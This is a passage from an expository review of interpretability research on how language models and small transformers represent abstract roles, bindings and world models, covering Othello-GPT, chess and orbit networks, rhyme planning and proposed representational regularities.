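To find out what the activity represents, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differ in either the role or the word, but not both:

| | First example | Second example | To complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Prompt 2 (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
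| Prompt 3 (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same third words, "iac" and "ptest", and the same right answer, but the third words play different roles. Yang and colleagues ran the model on Prompt 1, replacing the activity at the third words with the activity from Prompt 2. If that activity represented only the words, the replacement should change nothing, but if it represented their roles, the model should treat the pattern as ABB and shift towards "ixe", which isn't the right answer to either prompt. The model did shift towards "ixe" when they replaced the output of certain heads in early layers. They found the symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, by making the same replacement at the end of the prompt.

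Prompts 1 and 3 have the same roles but different answers. Replacing activity at the end of Prompt 1 with activity from Prompt 3 should therefore affect only heads that represent the word itself. These heads were in later layers, as the proposal predicted.

The measure was how far the replacement moved the model's preference from one word to the other. If "ks" leads "ixe" by 3 points in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and "ixe" leads by 1 point after the replacement, the effect is 4. Many heads contribute to the answer, so one head can have a clear effect without changing it.

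Yang and colleagues also disabled the heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds of head. When they disabled other heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to have the same effect. So the model relies on these heads, and the roles are more than information a probe can detect.

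The roles are not completely separate from the words, though. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were most similar when the roles matched, but they also retained some information about the particular words. Part of the activity was more abstract, since a probe trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of words was over 98% accurate with entirely different words. Yang and colleagues at first thought the model was more likely to approximate symbol processing than to carry it out exactly, but they left the question open in a later version of the paper.

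### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models they tested, which had between 2 and 72 billion weights. With ten examples per prompt, these models were almost perfect. Four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The link between the heads and success on the task supports the proposal, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show what produces the heads.

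The symbolic induction heads are different from the previously known, ordinary induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it, so it doesn't help with words that have not appeared before. Scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.11. Scores for the symbolic kind had a correlation of 0.86 with scores for heads that produce "function vectors", patterns of activity that represent the task the examples demonstrate.

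The three stages also appeared in letter puzzles, such as changing "i j k" to "i j l", and in word puzzles based on synonyms and antonyms. A symbol system could use one mechanism for all of these. In the model, the pattern task and the letter puzzles relied on similar heads, but their overlap with the word puzzles was low or negative, as was the overlap between the synonym and antonym puzzles. The model seems to repeat one strategy with partly different components, so success with one relation doesn't guarantee success with another.

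### How models keep pairs together

A model also has to keep track of which things belong together, which is part of the binding problem. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies prompts such as one stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

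They found that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to its activity for each name and each country. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country with the same tag. If f(a) represents country a and b(k) is the tag for pair number k, the activity at the country is

f(a) + b(k).

With two numbers instead of thousands, France might be (5, 1) and Thailand (2, 4), with tags (0.5, 0) for the first pair and (0, 0.5) for the second. The activity is then (5.5, 1) at France and (2, 4.5) at Thailand. Subtracting the first tag from the second gives (−0.5, 0.5). Adding this difference to the activity at France gives (5, 1.5), which is France with the second tag. Subtracting it from the activity at Thailand gives (2.5, 4), which is Thailand with the first tag. The model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok.

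Feng and Steinhardt estimated the real difference by averaging over 500 samples and made this change in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. Its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, meaning it almost always gave the other person's city. Changing the tags on the names had the same effect. Changing both restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the tags on each name and its country matched again. Adding random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

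Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each position, so the tag for Alice never mixes with the tag for Bob. Smolensky's tensor products needed multiplication because they had to store every binding in a single grid.

The tags also carry over between tasks. In a version with three people, where guessing would be right a third of the time, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with others. Tags from the same task gave 88% accuracy, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task with longer descriptions gave only 47%. Changing the tags was more effective in larger models, but one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

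Vegner and colleagues object that these experiments don't test systematicity. Alice can live in France, but France can't live in Alice, so the model never has to distinguish a sentence from its reverse. A shared tag shows that two items belong together but not which role each plays, so a model needs roles as well as tags to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

### Where binding breaks down

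Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to twenty and found that models combine three methods of retrieving an item. Suppose the model reads these two prompts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

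The answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced its activity at the end of the question with activity from the second. The new answer depends on what that activity represents:

| Method | What the activity represents | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

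The positional method worked well for the first and last pairs in a list. In the middle of a list of twenty, it explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers. Many of the other answers came from pairs close to the right position, as if the model located pairs only approximately. Feng and Steinhardt had found that models confuse tags that are very similar, so this may happen because neighbouring pairs in a long list have tags that are too close together.

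Models compensate with the other two methods. The lexical method can't answer "Who loves tea?", because a transformer reads from left to right and has not yet reached "tea" when it processes "Tim". The reflexive method covers that case with a direct pointer to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A simple model that combined all three methods predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

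A model can therefore still answer correctly when a position is blurred. But given twenty clients and their debts, its positional method retrieves the tenth less reliably than the first, whereas a computer program that stores the list retrieves both equally reliably. People also remember the beginning and end of a list best, so they write things down, and an AI doing an accountant's job could do the same.

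### The relational bottleneck

Language models learned these mechanisms from enormous amounts of text. Researchers can also design a network so that it has to rely on how items relate rather than on the particular items. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, use "relational bottleneck" for any mechanism that passes only the relations between objects to the part of a system that reasons.

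For example, a network might compare each pair of words in "iac ilege iac" and pass on 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first and second words give 0, the first and third give 1, and the second and third give 0. "Ptest yi ptest" also gives 0, 1, 0, while any ABB example gives 0, 0, 1. A network that receives only these numbers can't learn a rule that depends on particular words, so what it learns also applies to new words. Real versions learn how to compare objects, and they use degrees of similarity rather than only 1 or 0.

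One such design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, keeps roles and objects in separate parts of a memory. When researchers trained networks on patterns like ABA using only 5 of 100 objects, it was the only one they tested that generalised well to the other 95. Networks with a similar memory that did not separate roles from objects needed about ten times as much training data to learn relational tasks.

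Another, the Abstractor, is a transformer whose attention compares objects but copies in values that contain no information about those objects. Yang and colleagues got the idea of symbol abstraction heads from this design, and Llama appears to have learned something close to it. However, a bottleneck helps only when relations are all that matter. A network that discarded the words completely could identify the pattern ABA but couldn't answer "ks", so Llama also needs retrieval heads.

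### Diversity of data

Transformers have some helpful built-in features, such as separate keys and values and a way to compare items. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether symbol-like mechanisms depend on those features or on the training data. They trained networks from scratch on prompts with one complete example and one unfinished one, such as "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22", where the answer is "tok22". Most of the networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

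They measured how far a network relied on abstract roles by its "flip rate". To calculate it, they

1. averaged the network's activity at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts;
2. ran the network on a new ABA prompt, subtracting the ABA average at the third word and adding the ABB average, in every layer;
3. checked whether the network now gave the answer that ABB requires, and did the reverse for ABB prompts.

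The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer switches in this way. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular words, so a high rate means that the network uses a representation that works for any words. The rate rose with every kind of diversity they tried:

| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
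| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules (100 words) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Role bias | near 0% at full bias | 98% at no bias |

Role bias is the share of words that always play the same role in training, with half of those words always in role A and half always in role B. At full bias, every word has a fixed role, so a network can learn which words are A words and ignore the pattern.

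The result for 200 examples shows little, because those networks failed on new prompts. But the networks with a vocabulary of 100 words solved new prompts with at least 95% accuracy while their flip rate was only 5%, so their solution generalised without abstract roles. Li and Webb think it relied on simple statistics about individual words. It was also less robust. Networks with large vocabularies succeeded at every level of bias, but those with small vocabularies failed when they had trained at full bias and were then tested with A words in role B and B words in role A.

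The statistical solution didn't always last. When Li and Webb kept training the networks with vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights, never went through the statistical phase. With a vocabulary of 50 words, its flip rate was already 96% when it reached the accuracy threshold, compared with 0% for the larger network. The smaller network may have lacked the capacity to store the statistics.

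Changing the design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols, one at a time:

- Giving each position its own weights, so that positions no longer shared what they learned, left the flip rate at 100%.
- Making queries, keys and values identical also left it at 100%.
- Replacing the built-in comparison between items with a small learned network lowered it to about 90%.

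Even multilayer perceptrons, which pass the whole input through successive layers without attention, reached 100%. They took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for a transformer.

A second task gave similar results. It was like completing "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with "tall", but with arbitrary words. When Li and Webb exchanged the tags of the two pairs, transformers and perceptrons both had flip rates of 100%. The rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five words, and to 44% when every word served only as a name or only as a description.

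Together with the work on relational bottlenecks, these results suggest that a network's design affects how much training it needs to learn roles more than whether it can learn them. The smallest version of GPT-2 failed after training on ordinary text, but a network of the same design developed symbol abstraction heads when trained on the task itself, so the design did not cause GPT-2's failure.

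### Weighing the evidence

A network could have a flip rate of 100% without attaching any word to a variable. With only two rules, "the third word has role A" and "the pattern is ABA" are the same fact, so the network could store only whether the pattern is ABA. Yang and colleagues' test, which replaced activity at the third words, has the same weakness, though the retrieval heads provide separate evidence that Llama looks up the word in a role. The flip rate is even less specific for the perceptrons, because they have no separate activity for each position and Li and Webb had to change the state of the whole network.

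The small networks also solve the task differently from Llama. They have symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They store the two words of the unfinished example along separate directions, then rotate the activity according to the pattern so that the output reads the right word. Li and Webb suspect that a network needs more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other two kinds of head. Their experiments therefore help explain only the first of Llama's three stages. Their networks also trained only on this task, with up to five million different prompts, while such patterns were a tiny part of the text Llama trained on. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, likewise found that a two-layer model could learn abstract templates when trained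 on examples of them.

Both sides of the older debate can claim support from these findings. Yang and colleagues see evidence against the view that networks need built-in symbols, since nobody designed the heads they found. But they also think the findings vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they suggest that networks can learn abstract reasoning only by developing some form of symbol processing.

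The first conclusion is well supported, at least for simple patterns. The "only" in the second is too strong, since Li and Webb's networks could solve new prompts without abstract roles. However, that solution broke down when familiar words changed roles, as often happens in human work, such as when a client becomes a supplier. An AI that does such work reliably probably needs something like roles, but these can be learned and need not be exact.

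The heads keep some information about particular words, different relations use different heads, and tags become unreliable in long lists. One would expect these imperfections if the network had learned to approximate symbols, as Griffiths and colleagues propose. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network merely implements a symbol system, but a theory that included only the symbols would not predict the imperfections.

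The tasks are also far simpler than most human reasoning. None includes one structure nested inside another, as in "Maria imagined that the sailor loved the girl". In sentences like this, the same person can have one role in the inner sentence and a different one in the outer. Language models can answer questions about such sentences, but these experiments don't show whether the models use the same heads and tags to do so.

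## Whether trained networks hold models of their world

A network may keep track of who owes money to whom without representing how a payment changes the debts. To represent those changes, it needs a world model. Researchers have looked for world models mostly in networks trained on board games or planetary orbits, where they know the true state at every moment. Some of these networks represent the state and use it. Others predict accurately but make little use of the state when they learn a new task.

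### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a disc's colour late in the game may depend on many earlier moves.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in lists of moves such as "D3, C5, F6". *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a network with about 25 million weights that learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data did not state that the squares formed a grid, that there were two players or that discs could change colour.

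Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that took a weighted sum of the activity did poorly, but small neural networks did better. Goldstein and Levinstein worried that such a probe might compute the board state rather than find it in the network's activity, so the more important test was an intervention.

Suppose it is black's turn and a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because the new disc would trap the two white ones. If a researcher edits the network's activity so that the black disc becomes white on its internal board, nothing in that row makes the move legal. If the network uses that board to choose moves, it should stop predicting this one. When Li and colleagues made edits of this kind, the predictions changed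 to fit the altered board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network labels discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The network predicts moves for both sides, and these labels let it use the same rule for each. They also explain why the simplest probes had failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn can compute that. When Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine" and "theirs" instead, weighted sums of the network's activity were enough to read the board, and they could change the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to that activity.

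### Several games in one network

A language model has to learn many sets of rules at once, such as the grammars of different languages. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied a small version of this problem by training each network on two games. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and players may move next to any of their own discs.

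The networks predicted moves almost as well as possible in both games. They mostly used one shared representation of the board, though they could have used a separate one for each game. Chawla and colleagues could change a disc in a network's representation of one game by adding the direction they had found for that disc in the other game. This worked nearly as well as adding the direction found in the same game.

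A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the same disc in the two versions had a similarity of 0.03, no more than chance. But a single rotation of the whole space raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Chawla and colleagues then gave the network ordinary games and rotated its activity at one layer at a time. At every layer except the last, this made the network predict the right moves for the scrambled version, so it had learned the same arrangement of squares for both sets of names.

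Some openings are legal in two games but lead to different boards. If both games are equally likely, and one allows four moves and the other five, a move legal in both should get a probability of 0.5/4 + 0.5/5 = 0.225. Chawla and colleagues found components in the middle layers that represent which game is being played. Changing the activity of these components changed which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

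### Detecting illegal moves

A world model also has to represent how the board may change, so Cao and colleagues looked for the rules of the game in Othello-GPT. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves never exceeded about 7% and was highest late in the game. Probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart.

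Cao and colleagues also found a way to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. It compares how much the network's activity changes from turn to turn before and after a given move. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoding the activity differently raised this to about 75%. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the difference, so this is weaker evidence than the edits to the board.

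### Floors and ceilings

Probe scores are often hard to interpret, because the input may already give away much of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, such as the letters in a place name. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap between them that a probe recovers is

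U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where R² is the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. Garg calls the gap "headroom". Suppose two probes both score 0.6. With a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, U is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, it is 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained a network to combine the results of scientific studies, and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the studies became noisier. The score fell because there was less to learn from the noisier studies, not because the network's representation got worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

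Garg then calculated floors for four well-known probing studies. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the others, Garg assumed a ceiling of 1, which can only make U too low. For categories such as "black" or "true", accuracy replaces R².

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
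| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Locations within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | none that is clear |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Users' age, gender, education and status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | too little headroom to judge |

(The 92% comes from unrounded scores.) The floor for Othello comes from a predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips. This predictor beats the simple probe for black and white, so that probe's 74% isn't evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" is much more convincing, since it could hardly reach 99% unless the network had computed the flips.

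Place names also contain clues to location, because names from the same region tend to share spellings. Short sequences of letters explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. But the published probes of the language model Llama-2 explained between 63% and 77% of the variation that the letters left unexplained, for places in the world and in the United States. For places in New York City, the probes did no better than the names alone, which often include a borough or a number.

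The truth probes were trained on statements comparing numbers and also worked on translations, where the wording patterns the floor had learned were useless. Other probes, trained on both plain and negated statements about cities, were 96–99% accurate on negated translations, where the floor was again at chance. This only partly answers the finding that the word "not" can make a truth probe fail, because these probes were trained on negated examples. The results for user traits are uninformative because the conversations were written to reveal the traits. Like any probe score, a high U doesn't show that the network uses the information.

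### Taxi routes and a hostile opponent

A network can also predict ordinary sequences accurately with a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The transformers nearly always gave valid directions. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these directions contained nonexistent streets, and the transformers performed badly with detours.

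In the same study, as Cao and colleagues recount, a network trained on championship Othello games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. It produced mostly invalid games if someone replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. A network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random games visit positions that good players avoid, so a network is less likely to succeed by learning typical sequences. Li and Webb found that varied data had a similar benefit for abstract roles.

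Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched more aggressively for failures, using chess. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample refutes soundness. To find one, they use an opponent that always plays legally and picks the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

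None of their 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. The opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in under 40% of games that began with familiar openings, but in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. Soundness is a strict standard, since people who had to play from a list of moves without seeing the board would also make mistakes. But the rules are the same after a random opening, so a network that applied them to a reliable internal representation of the board should not have done so much worse in those games.

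Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the chessboard from the networks, and tested the networks against an opponent designed to make the probe's board inaccurate. For the networks trained on the most data, at most 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent forced would have been legal on the probe's board. So when one of these networks played an illegal move, it usually contained the information needed to tell that the move was illegal.

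They conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their networks. Their evidence is incomplete, because they read the board from the last layer, where the network only has to convert its activity into a move. A board that mattered in earlier layers could still be readable there when it no longer had any effect, as happened with the count of objects in pictures. They also didn't edit the board in earlier layers, which researchers had done with Othello-GPT.

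### Teaching a network something new

A scientist with a good theory can learn a lot from a few measurements. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, apply the same idea to networks. If a network has learned a world model, that model should shape how it extends a small amount of new data. To test this, they

1. give every state of the world, such as every Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1;
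2. retrain the network on 100 examples of sequences with their labels;
3. record its predictions for other sequences;
4. repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

They call the test an inductive bias probe, and it produces two scores. The first measures whether the network respects states, meaning that it gives the same answer to sequences that lead to the same state. The second measures whether it distinguishes states, meaning that it doesn't treat different ones as the same:

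respecting = probability of equal predictions, given the same state

distinguishing = 1 − probability of equal predictions, given different states

Suppose two orders of play lead to the same board. If the network's predictions for them agree in 90 of the 100 repetitions, the first score is 0.9. If its predictions for two different boards differ in 40 repetitions, the second score is 0.4. A perfect learner would get 1 and 0.5, because two random labels differ half the time. A network that always predicted 0 would get 1 and 0. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

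A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. One with the same design but not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello did not make the transformer tend more to generalize by board, although 99.9% of the trained transformer's top predictions were legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks group together boards that allow the same legal moves. The transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. When they retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which was all its original task required.

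### Good orbits and bad physics

The same paper describes a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits well. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet had not moved.

Isaac Newton explained such orbits by a force between sun and planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

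where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to predict the force at each point of an orbit, starting with our own solar system, where they gave it 1% of the true values. Its predictions were poor. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions.

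The program found a different law in each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Given predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time. The formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the transformer had five laws of its own, because the program will always return some formula, even when it is fitting inaccurate predictions.

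The task was also hard because a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so a network can't infer that mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two measurements from each test system in the training data, and by rescaling the forces in our solar system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and again got a wrong result, a force that fell exponentially with distance.

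Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that much of the problem was the format of the data. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places. A probe along the best direction in its token representations explained only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud.

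Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a transformer could use. Predicting the next position with Newton's laws requires only the last two. If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along a line, it would coast to 14 in the next step without any force, so arriving at 13.9 shows that a force pulled it back.

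With two positions, a probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could now read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The transformers given 100 positions seem to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. A less general model can predict more accurately, as it did here, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

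The evidence for the Newtonian version is incomplete, however. Every planet in this simulation orbits an identical sun, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the transformer receives as input. The transformer probably computed the force, because a weighted sum of the coordinates could not produce it. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the represented force would change the predicted orbit.

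### Planning a rhyme

World models matter partly for planning, but a language model produces one word at a time and could in principle write without looking ahead. The first good evidence that a model in commercial use does look ahead came from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 27 March 2025), which described the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein cite its study of rhyming.

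Given a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers altered the representation of "rabbit" that had formed before the second line began, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model often improvises or their method misses some plans.

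Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model's representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words in between. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Of five open Qwen-3 models that they analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off its features for the coming word made "an" less likely. In models that had failed, making the corresponding features five times as strong made "an" more likely. But when the models wrote couplets, even the larger ones seldom worked backwards from the rhyme.

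A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models, and in all of them a probe at the end of the first line could predict the coming rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the second line. The others relied on the word they had to rhyme with. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in several smaller models, which seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach it.

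By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. That study steers a model towards a particular rhyme or answer, and Hanna and Ameisen found that steering could produce some planning that the models rarely did by themselves. A model may be able to follow a plan that researchers insert even if it doesn't normally make one itself.

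Newer but less direct evidence comes from a stronger model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. For Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had planned "rabbit" ahead of time. Anthropic warns that such descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and a description alone does not show that the model used the plan.

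Planning a rhyme requires a model of the upcoming text, but not of rabbits or carrots. These results are therefore evidence that a network trained to predict the next word can look ahead, but they have little bearing on LeCun's doubts about whether such networks model the physical world.

### Why a network can use a state but not reuse it

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves, but a similar transformer showed no tendency to generalize according to board position when it was retrained on random labels. These findings are compatible because the edits test whether the network uses its board representation for the task it was trained on, while the retraining measures which representations it uses to learn a new task.

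The activity that represents the board also contains information about the order of the moves and which moves are legal. With only 100 examples, retraining can teach the network to predict the new labels from any of these. If it learns to predict them from the order of moves, it may give different answers for the same board.

Learning random labels is also an unusual task. A network that represents a board as 64 separate squares will tend to predict similar labels for two boards that differ by one disc, as people probably would. The test counts this as a failure to distinguish states, although it would be sensible in most real tasks.

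Vafa and colleagues' own results support this reading. They also trained networks to answer questions that depend on the board in a regular way. First training the transformer to predict Othello moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs, and from 86% to 97% at judging whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half. The transformer had learned something about the board that it could reuse, even if it didn't reuse it in every task.

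How a network computes its board may also limit how it can use that board. Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover some situations. Cao and colleagues describe one of the Lin group's findings, a neuron that responds to a trapping move and updates the network's board. Together, such rules can produce a board that is nearly always right in familiar games but wrong in a rare position that none of them covers.

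Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this kind of knowledge fractured understanding. On this account, networks often have internal models that capture real regularities and support reliable predictions. But these models tend to consist of pieces that work locally, without a few general principles to unify them. This account fits the Othello and chess networks well, but it fits the orbit study less well, because an ellipse is a compact and general description of an orbit. That transformer failed instead to get from its knowledge of orbits to the forces.

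Training does little to make a network represent more than its task requires. A network that only predicts legal moves has one narrow goal, so it doesn't need a full world model under the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which concerns agents with many goals. Chawla and colleagues' networks used a shared representation of the board for two games, but they had trained on both, so sharing helped them from the start.

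### From small networks to frontier models

The Othello and orbit networks are tiny by current standards, and each saw only one kind of data, so their failures are weak evidence about systems trained on physics textbooks and thousands of different tasks. Broad training should favour representations that are useful for many tasks, and a language model can also write down a law and calculate with it.

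Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The prompt called the force values only "outcomes", but a physicist could have worked out what they were. In the paper's printed example, multiplying each value by the square of the distance always gives about 0.0212, and Newton's law implies that this product is constant.

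That result is weak evidence about today's systems because it covers five solar systems and models from 2025, and the researchers could not retrain the models or run the full test. GPT-6 Astra's later success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for the opposite conclusion, but that evidence is behavioural, and nobody has shown which internal states the model used.

The positive findings from small networks may not carry over unchanged to frontier models either. Researchers can check a probe of Othello-GPT against the true board, but there is no complete list of the states a frontier model would need to represent. The rhyming studies also show that models of similar design can differ in whether they use the same readable information. Finding out whether a particular frontier model plans or keeps track of a situation therefore requires testing that model, preferably by changing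 its internal state.

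## Whether the regularities found so far amount to a qualitative advance

If researchers knew general rules for how networks represent things, they would not have to study each new model from the beginning. They have proposed several such rules since 2022, and some hold in many networks. But a rule that fits every network examined so far can still do little more than describe those networks.

### Four tests

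Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table did more than describe the known elements, because he used it to predict the properties of gallium before anyone had found it. A regularity of representation would be an advance of that kind if it passed four tests:

- Prediction: researchers can work out in advance how a network or brain that nobody has examined will represent something.
- Control: they can use the rule to change what a system does, reliably and without side effects.
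- Learning: they can use it to build systems that learn faster or generalize better.
- Generality: it holds across networks of different designs, and in people and animals too.

A rule can be useful without passing all four tests. Backpropagation, Joscha Bach's example of a regularity, passes the learning test but not the prediction test. Generality matters because, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, researchers would have to decipher each network separately if similar networks did not develop similar mechanisms.

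### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's activity is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it a simple form. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the activity records. If features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activity is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

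where each W is the direction for one feature.

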